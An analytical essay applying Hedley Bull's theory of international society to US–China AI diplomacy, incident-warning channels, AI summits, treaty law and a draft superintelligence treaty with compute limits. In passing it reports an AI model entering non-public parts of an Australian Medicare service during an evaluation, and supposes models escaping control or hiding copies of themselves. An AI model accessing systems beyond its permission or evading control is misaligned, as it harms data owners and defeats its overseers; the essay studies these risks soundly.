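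Lack of verification is less serious for rules that each side would want to keep anyway, such as those on nuclear launch decisions, but it is very serious for limits on training. A government that secretly kept improving its models while its rival paused could gain the decisive lead that each side fears the other will get. No summit in 2026 produced a public plan for checking what each side was training.

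The three powers in Shenzhen have the largest nuclear arsenals, but Russia is not a leading AI developer. Britain and the European Union, which do more than Russia to test or regulate advanced models, were absent. So were the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies the United States and China need for advanced chips or the machines that make them. As Bukovansky and colleagues would expect, the right states to manage nuclear weapons are not necessarily the right ones to manage AI.

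China and Russia had objected to this kind of exclusion six months earlier. The News' *Russia, China in warning over return to law of the jungle* (2026) reports that in May Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration rejecting attempts by "a number of states to unilaterally manage global affairs". They evidently meant the West, and they could reply that three powers acting together are not acting unilaterally. Countries such as Indonesia or Brazil may see little difference between being excluded by the West and being excluded by three powers. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters after the summit.

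Eyal was talking about the sentence on international courts, which also suggests that the leaders were looking after themselves. In 2023 the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, which Moscow denies. The Court's critics have a reasonable legal case, because the United States, China and Russia never joined it and have long disputed its power over the officials of non-members. Still, the managers used their first joint declaration partly to protect state officials, including Putin, who was in the room. Walt warned about this kind of claim to special rights.

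Trump also had domestic reasons for wanting a summit. Analysts told Reuters that he hoped to improve his standing after his party lost control of Congress that month, and Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused him of betraying the country for a photo opportunity. But leaders who want publicity can still make useful agreements. Richard Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972, during his re-election campaign, and signed the first limits on long-range missiles. Those limits outlasted his presidency because they were in writing and each government could check whether the other was keeping them. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI had no published text, so a later president could easily drop it or deny that it existed.

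Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. According to AsiaOne, they would probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. The crowded agenda could help them manage AI risk if one side offered chips or lower tariffs in return for limits on training. It could equally lead them to give up an AI safeguard in a deal over soybeans, with no other country present to object.

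## Does AI diplomacy do what Bull said diplomacy does?

When presidents meet for an hour or two, officials do most of the work before and afterwards. Bull counted both the meeting and the officials' work as diplomacy. In *The Anarchical Society*, he gave diplomacy five functions. Diplomats carry messages between governments, negotiate agreements, gather information about foreign countries, and reduce friction between states. They also symbolise the existence of a society of states by doing all this under shared conventions.

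Of the functions Bull gave diplomacy, only negotiation has to end in an agreement. A government can therefore reject global rules for AI and still practise a good deal of AI diplomacy, as the Trump administration has done.

### Communication, from Geneva to the incident channel

Bull put communication first among diplomacy's functions because he thought states that cannot exchange messages cannot form a society or even a system. Envoys have immunity to protect that communication, since other rulers would soon stop sending envoys to a king who killed them.

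The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November. The American delegation, led by officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a senior foreign ministry official, complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round. Six months after the meeting, the two presidents agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to know whether the Geneva talks helped.

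The next dedicated talks came more than two years later, after developers had released several generations of models. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to be more transparent with each other. Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

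After Trump and Xi met, both governments said they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are nearly the same. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese text. The difference in terms is probably harmless, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an "AI incident" might one day argue that it was not an "SI incident".

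Neither text gave much more detail. The American fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) summarises a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. He expected the two countries to use the wider dialogue to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight.

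A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one. China's public summary had not listed the topics Bessent expected to discuss. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

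In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, then for a warning to succeed, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell Washington, American officials would have had to judge it serious enough to report, and Beijing would have had to believe them. If each of these four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 per cent of warnings would succeed (0.8^4).

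The first two steps depend on a company. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the planned channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which exchange arms control notifications around the clock. A government knows what it has done with its own missiles but may not know what a private company's model has done. The American government only encourages companies to share their models with it, and some of the hacking incidents of 2026 came to light only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless states also regulate the companies. This is a little too strong, because a government may hear about an incident from its intelligence services or from the victim, but regulation would make warnings much more reliable.

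Governments also need to feel safe sending a warning. If Beijing treated Washington's first warning as a confession and responded with sanctions, Washington would hesitate to send a second. The two countries could apply the principle behind the immunity of envoys and agree not to use a promptly sent warning against the sender. Neither September text contains such a promise.

Commentators have compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet Union accepted the American proposal for a direct line in April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum in June, and the teleprinter link opened on 30 August. The memorandum specified the cables, machines and encryption in detail but defined when to use the line only as "in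 time of emergency". A channel can still work without an agreed threshold for its use, as this one did during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, not joining the fighting.

Johnson could decide what counted as an emergency, and he commanded the aircraft he was writing about. An official who receives a vague report from an AI company needs more guidance than he did. But the hotline took nearly five months to open after the Soviet Union accepted the idea. The AI channel was only ten weeks old in early December 2026, so by that standard it was not yet late.

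It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The two governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which might count as the promised exchange. But AsiaOne mentioned neither a separate session nor the incident channel in its account of Bessent's interview after the trip. In Shenzhen Xi was still calling for the two countries to strengthen communication on AI security risks, according to Xinhua. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that specialists had met or that the channel was open.

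Diplomacy had therefore done much more to improve communication between the leaders, who met three times in 2026, than between the officials who would have to handle an accident.

### Negotiation at the AI summits

Bull thought governments could reach agreement only where their interests overlapped. A good diplomat finds the overlap and persuades both sides that it exists. Governments have looked for it at four large AI summits.

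| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the European Union | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
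| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on the impact of AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

The Seoul summit came closest to limiting development. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to discuss proposals in Paris. Sixteen companies went further, promising to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those that published policies for doing this.

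These promises are probably the best result of the summits, because they came from the companies that train the models. One of the sixteen companies was Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, which accepted limits at a summit where the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. But each company sets its own thresholds and can relax them.

In Paris the French hosts gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy, and the final statement contained no thresholds. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The United States also refused, but it was more worried about excessive regulation. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign but given the Americans another reason not to.

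The New Delhi declaration brought both back. It was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government endorsed the declaration anyway, which shows how little it required.

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) suggests another reason these texts avoid limits. He reviewed international documents up to mid-2025 and found three recurring assumptions: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings opportunities and risks together. The Bletchley declaration, for instance, balanced "enormous global opportunities" against possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The assumption of inevitability matters most for negotiation, because diplomats who accept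 it can bargain over how people should use the next model but are unlikely to ask whether a company should build it.

Talks on military AI have lost support over time. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. China declined to endorse a more detailed text in Seoul the following year. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

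The American and Chinese governments have found some overlap by themselves, on nuclear decisions, misuse by criminals and, less clearly, military operations, but none of it limits AI development. Arms control takes time, as defenders of this diplomacy can fairly say, but the talks that produced the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles lasted about two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. By December 2026, a similar period after the Geneva meeting, the American and Chinese governments had not publicly begun to negotiate limits on training AI.

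### What diplomats can learn about secret training runs

Governments want to know their rivals' secrets while keeping their own, yet they let foreign diplomats live in their capitals and report home. Bull explained this by reciprocity, since each government tolerates the other's embassy in order to have its own. He also noticed that governments often want rivals to know some things, such as their military strength, which cannot deter anybody if it is completely hidden.

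A developer may train a model on thousands of chips inside a data centre for weeks or months. An ambassador cannot see this, and a host government that wants to keep it secret will not describe it. Intelligence services can learn more by photographing the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment from satellites, tracing chip purchases, intercepting messages or recruiting an employee. They may be able to estimate how much computing power a rival has, but they learn much less about what the resulting model can do. Governments also hesitate to use such findings in public or in negotiations, because doing so may expose the source.

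Independent evaluators can learn the most about a model itself. METR's investigation of Anthropic and the British institute's tests of unreleased American models both gave outsiders information that satellites cannot provide. But both depended on the developer's permission. Evaluators see only the models that the developer chooses to show them, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before publication. A company that wanted to conceal a dangerous training run would not invite evaluators.

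Diplomats are better placed to discover what a government knows, fears and intends. Bessent has proposed that the two countries compare how they review models, which could reveal a lot. If Chinese officials said they examine a model only shortly before its public release, Washington would learn that Beijing might know nothing about more powerful models that companies used internally. Beijing could learn the same about Washington. Each government would then have reason to worry less about the other's secret plans and more about what both were failing to see.

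According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, said the two countries might begin such conversations by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold them back. For example, they might compare how they test whether a model obeys an instruction to stop, without naming any model.

Diplomats can also help the other two groups do their work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with their arms agreements. They had been photographing each other's missile sites for years, and diplomacy made this irritating practice reassuring. A comparable step for AI would be a promise to admit evaluators whom both governments trusted, or not to disguise large data centres.

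The Bletchley summit gave governments a shared source of information by commissioning a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with advisers from about 30 countries. Because governments have a common account of the research, their diplomats need not begin by arguing about what a model can do. However, the report relies mainly on published evidence, and the experts who write it have no power to inspect secret projects.

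Diplomacy alone has achieved almost nothing on secret training runs. But it can still correct a mistaken belief about a rival's intentions, which satellite photographs and model tests cannot easily do.

### Reducing friction

Pride, suspicion and careless language can set governments against one another even when their interests do not conflict. Bull thought diplomats reduced this friction through tact and convention, and by appealing to the other side's interests instead of accusing it of wrongdoing.

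Friction over AI was high in September 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race. Chinese state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of spreading fear to help the United States. The tone calmed around the Washington summit, and Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly guard against malicious use of AI.

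Both sides also found flattering explanations for the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for an AI dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent had said China was willing to talk because it was behind. The accounts can hardly both be right, but each let its government attend without looking weak at home.

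The relationship also survived quarrels that might once have ended the talks. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan, but the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. A spying scandal involving Nvidia, the American chip designer, was in the news at the time. Bessent said that the leaders did not discuss it, and avoiding a subject is an old way to keep a meeting civil.

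A much more dangerous episode had occurred that spring. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays CNN's account that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept it by force.

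The AI incident channel might not have helped. Bessent described it as a way for governments to report incidents involving their own models, but the American officers did not know that a model had misled them, so they had nothing to report. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, though they might not have believed the answer. Ordinary military communications are the right channel for that question, and the two governments also promised in September to improve them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces.

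Such lines do not always work. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to speak to him. In a dispute over a runaway AI model, a government could likewise show its anger by refusing to answer, just when it most needed to understand what had happened.

Diplomacy has reduced friction more successfully than it has limited AI, but much of that success depends on Trump and Xi personally. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Bull expected an institution to outlast the people who run it. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability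 "more durable and institutionalized". If so, the incident channel matters more than the leaders' friendship, but it is unstaffed.

### The United Nations and the society of states

Ambassadors of hostile countries sit in the same room at state ceremonies and follow the same rules of precedence. Bull saw this as visible evidence that their governments recognise one another as members of a society. He thought this symbolism mattered more when states had few other bonds.

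Early AI diplomacy performed this function quite well. At Bletchley, American and Chinese officials appeared together and accepted the same description of the danger. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first in March and China led the second in July, and the two rivals co-sponsored each other's texts.

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general examined seven major international AI initiatives outside the United Nations and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Natorski notes that the body counted hundreds of sets of guidelines and principles but found no framework that was both comprehensive and representative.

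The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss AI, and companies and researchers also take part. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

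The bodies that best represent the whole society of states have mandates that exclude military AI, so they cannot deal with the part of the competition that frightens the great powers most. This limit probably made the bodies easier to create, and they can still discuss much else, including loss of control over civilian models.

The United States voted against the panel's members, and Stan reports that it also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios supported the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American government therefore accepts diplomacy as a way to deal with a rival but resists it as an expression of common membership of international society. Bull would still have called talks with a rival diplomacy, but they symbolise a relationship between two powers more than a society to which Kenya and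 Brazil also belong.

Companies further complicate the symbolism, because their heads appeared alongside presidents and prime ministers at several summits. Natorski argues that states still had the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out. This supports Bull's picture of a society of states, but the texts contain mostly voluntary commitments, and companies control the models.

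### Whether talk without limits lowers the risk

Diplomacy can make an AI crisis less likely without limiting AI. The risk of a crisis depends on how often serious incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose a warning channel halves the chance of escalation, but more capable models cause three times as many incidents. The risk then rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), whereas without the channel it would have tripled. The channel is well worth having, even though it only partly offsets the increase in incidents.

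Similarly, the hotline set up in 1963 made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to correct a misunderstanding, while both went on building missiles for another nine years. The hotline may have made an accidental war less likely, but the additional missiles would have made any war worse.

Communication helps least against loss of control. A warning that a model has escaped is useful if the other country can still disconnect vulnerable networks or repair the weakness the model is exploiting, but not if the model has already hidden copies of itself where nobody can find them. A warning system also doesn't stop either country from seeking a decisive advantage.

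Talks that produce no limits on AI may also do harm, because a government can point to its dialogue with a rival whenever someone asks why it has not slowed its own developers. But ending the talks would give the American and Chinese governments little reason to accept limits in 2026, and officials who have never dealt with one another are unlikely to negotiate well in an emergency. The hotline was only a small agreement, yet the American and Soviet governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later.

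The governments could start sending a daily test message on the AI channel before they agree on a definition of "incident". The operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline tested it every hour, and the Americans sometimes sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain. A daily test would reveal no secrets, and each government would know that somebody was at the other end.

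## Can international law restrain frontier AI development?

The American and Chinese understandings on AI in 2026 were political promises, which a later president could drop without breaking any law. A treaty would bind whoever held office next. Bull thought legal obligation mattered, but he did not think law alone could make states keep their promises.

### What law does in Bull's account

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull described three functions of international law. The most basic is to identify the society of sovereign states as the supreme principle of human political organisation, rather than a world empire or a community of individuals without states. Second, law sets out the rules of coexistence, which limit violence, require states to keep agreements and protect each state's jurisdiction. Third, it helps secure compliance with these rules and any others that states adopt.

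Because the law addresses states, an AI treaty would make Washington answerable for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Beijing answerable for Moonshot.

Bull thought states keep an agreement mainly because they value its purpose, fear a stronger state might punish them, or want others to keep it too. Law adds to these motives by letting governments announce what they intend, reassure one another, specify exactly what they have agreed, and make the promise solemn enough that others expect it to last.

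The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that law is the command of a sovereign, so rules between states could only be a kind of morality. Bull gave more weight to the behaviour of governments, which employ legal advisers, argue with one another in legal terms and keep most of the rules most of the time. Germany treated international law as binding even as it broke it in August 1914. Its chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to the Reichstag that the invasion of Belgium was illegal, pleaded necessity and promised to make good the wrong.

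Bull also accepted Oppenheim's view that international law needs a balance of power to deter breaches. An AI treaty would therefore be weakest if one side's lead began to compound, which is also when that side would gain most by leaving.

According to E-IR, Bull held that order may or may not involve formal rules and a means of enforcing them. Humphreys counts Bull's attention to informal norms among the insights that have lasted. Frontier AI development may therefore be under some restraint even though no treaty covers it, but any such restraint has no agreed text.

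### The Council of Europe and the General Assembly

The broadest binding text on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signatories must ratify the convention before it binds them. China took no part in the negotiations.

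The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights and democratic institutions. They must assess the risks and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But its exemptions cover most of what a government worried about frontier AI would want to control:

- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law.
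- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures of its own choosing.

The research exemption matters most here because a company could spend months training a dangerous model, and the convention might not apply until somebody tested or used it.

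The General Assembly's AI resolutions have wider support but no binding force. The March and July 2024 resolutions leave out military AI, which the Assembly addressed in a separate resolution that December. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the Assembly treated companies gently in the March resolution. It asked governments, and others "where applicable", to avoid AI systems that unduly endanger human rights, but only encouraged companies to obey the law that already applies to them.

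UN General Assembly resolutions can be a first step toward a treaty. In December 1963 the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and just over three years later governments turned most of it into the Outer Space Treaty. However, both space powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, wanted that treaty, whereas the United States has rejected global governance of AI.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

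Governments' longest-running effort to make new AI law concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

The seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. At the mid-point, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted far more than half the parties as supporters of such an instrument. Their proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.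 At about two in the morning the text still included negotiating prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three they had been removed. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Like Russia, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that drafting of the rules will continue until 2028, and that the expert group will recommend whether they should be binding.

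The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. In the ministry's favor, diplomats now have a mandate to draft something. But any party can still block the result, and the states most able to build these weapons have the most reason to block it.

The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this in 1997, after failing to get a full ban on anti-personnel mines under the same convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, but most other states did, and the use of mines fell sharply. Security fears can still weaken such a treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. A frontier AI treaty made in this way would have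 a worse weakness from the start, since it would bind nearly every country except the two with the leading developers.

### Whether older duties reach AI

States also have general duties that predate AI, including a duty to prevent activities on their territory from causing serious harm to other countries. In a case that ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

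In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this duty in articles on hazardous activities. The articles would require a state to authorise a hazardous activity in advance, assess the danger and notify countries at risk, but governments have never turned them into a treaty. They cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which fits the fear about frontier AI fairly well, but they apply only to harm through "physical consequences". A model that helped to release a pathogen or wreck a power station would probably meet that condition, but one that copied itself onto foreign servers might not.

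The duty to prevent cross-border harm requires diligence, so a state does not breach it just because harm occurs. A government that had required tests and acted on the results could argue that it had done enough, and nobody has settled what diligence means for a training run. States would also usually start arguing about a breach only after the damage was done. The Trail Smelter dispute took well over a decade to settle even though the farmers knew where the fumes came from, whereas the victims of an escaped model would not know its source.

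The duty not to intervene in another state's affairs covers little of AI development. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it coerces a state over matters it has a right to decide freely, such as its political system. Using AI to disable a country's election computers would probably qualify. Training a model at home does not coerce other states, even if it alarms them. Restricting a rival's access to chips probably does not breach the duty either, since the Court did not regard the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach.

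The same judgment poses a more serious obstacle, because the Court said that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments unless that state has accepted it. If a government regards frontier AI as part of its military strength, other states can limit it only with that government's consent.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Many proposals seek to obtain that consent. Natorski cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals for global AI institutions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed proposals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example of what governments could sign.

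The draft limits the amount of computation in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. It measures computation in arithmetic operations and computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a declared and monitored site. The table shows how long a run at each limit would take at the chips' full rated speed. Real runs might take twice as long.

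| Operations | Rule for larger runs | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Only with approval | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 | No further training of models that predate the treaty | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | Prohibited | 2 years | 28 hours |

The upper limit is lower than the total training compute of some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

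Limits on computation alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a permitted cluster of 16 chips could match a training run at today's upper limit in about four weeks instead of two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. It allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

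Each government would have 120 days to find its large clusters, move them into declared sites and hand over a register of them. A run that needed approval could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agreed in writing. Governments would look for hidden projects with satellites and other intelligence, interview researchers, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. If they suspected a secret site, they could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

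An Executive Council would run the system and decide by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A state could leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it would have to send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. The draft also allows members to use force as a last resort against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

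### What Bull's account predicts about compliance

A government that fully shared MIRI's fears would have little reason to cheat, since a secret superintelligence would kill its own people too. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals facing an urgent common threat. The comparison fits Bull's view that shared purposes encourage compliance more than legal form does. But such coalitions depend on their members continuing to see the same threat. The American–Soviet alliance against Hitler, for example, broke up within a few years of his defeat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. Trump's description of extinction fears as a "sick conspiracy" suggests that this had not changed in Washington a year later.

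Governments with milder fears would need to be confident of catching a cheat, but the draft leaves a gap in detection. It estimates that intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. According to the table, a site just below that size could complete a prohibited run in a day or two. For smaller sites, the treaty would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and the honesty of the local police. A much larger run would be harder to hide because 10,000 H100s at half speed would need nearly eight months for 10^26 operations, which gives informants more time.

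The challenge inspections are weaker than they look because each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States an inspection of an American one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, yet states still went decades without requesting one. The other side could still learn something from a veto and respond by resuming its own training. The threat of that response, more than the inspections, would hold the two powers to the agreement, but only while neither could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed.

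Countries outside the council would object that its members could amend the treaty by agreement among themselves and bind everyone else. Brazil or Indonesia, for example, could be bound by a rule it had never accepted unless it left the treaty and gave up its chips. This procedure makes the treaty quick to update, but it removes much of the consent that makes states regard a treaty as law. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, which would ease the objection but also add more vetoes.

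The exit terms require a state to disarm just when it thinks its survival is at stake. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite years of foreign pressure. Scher and colleagues discuss this case and suggest stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips permanently. These would work without the departing government's cooperation, but either country could also use them to damage the other's economy, so both would need great trust in the treaty before installing them.

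### Slow law and early law

Sceptics can point out that only states willing to be bound will sign, and that even they negotiate slowly. If the Geneva talks produce a text in 2028, they will have taken 14 years. If the trend in METR's tests continued, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2028.

Chesterman adds that AI is hard to define because the term covers a huge range of software, whereas nuclear energy involves known techniques and scarce materials. The draft treaties illustrate this problem. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. A separate draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also hold back human-level AI, a much lower threshold. Chesterman also sees no political appetite for an AI agency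 like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), partly because no AI disaster has been comparable to Hiroshima.

The best answer to the problem of definition is to regulate something countable. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for their own limits. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of probable breaches, largely because seismic waves gave an uncertain measure of an explosion's size. In 1988 scientists from each country went to the other's test site to measure an explosion directly. The two governments still quarrelled over compliance, but because the limit was a number, they could use instruments to check it. The Shenzhen understanding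 on military AI has no public text, so it offers nothing comparable.

Governments can also make international law quickly when they have prepared for it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention that required states to notify others of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. The negotiators worked quickly partly because in 1985 the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents.

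For frontier AI, this is a reason to draft treaties before states are willing to sign them. But the nuclear convention came after the accident, and Chesterman warns that global institutions for AI might arrive only after the first true AI emergency. A treaty could still help after a large cyberattack or a model that escaped for a week, but not after an irreversible loss of control. Limits on training would therefore have to be adopted before such a loss, while governments still disagreed about whether they were necessary.

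A duty to report accidents requires much less agreement. The United States and China could define a notifiable incident as one in which a model escapes its developer's control and may reach networks in another country. Officials on the new incident channel would then know when they had to call, and the duty would not slow anyone's training.

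## Can war or the threat of it restrain AI development?

No police force could make the United States or China keep an AI treaty, so the draft treaty on superintelligence would let its members use force as a last resort. For centuries, states have enforced rules by fighting. Bull (1977), in *War and International Order*, concluded that war had been an institution of international society "and remains one".

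### War limited by rules

Bull defined war as organised violence between political units. He thought it could destroy the society of states, but that states had also used it to maintain that society. Williams, in *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities*, sets out the three functions Bull gave war: enforcing international law, preserving the balance of power and, "more doubtfully", bringing about just change. The coalitions against Napoleon are an example of war preserving the balance of power. For just change, Bull pointed to cases in which other states acquiesced, such as India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961.

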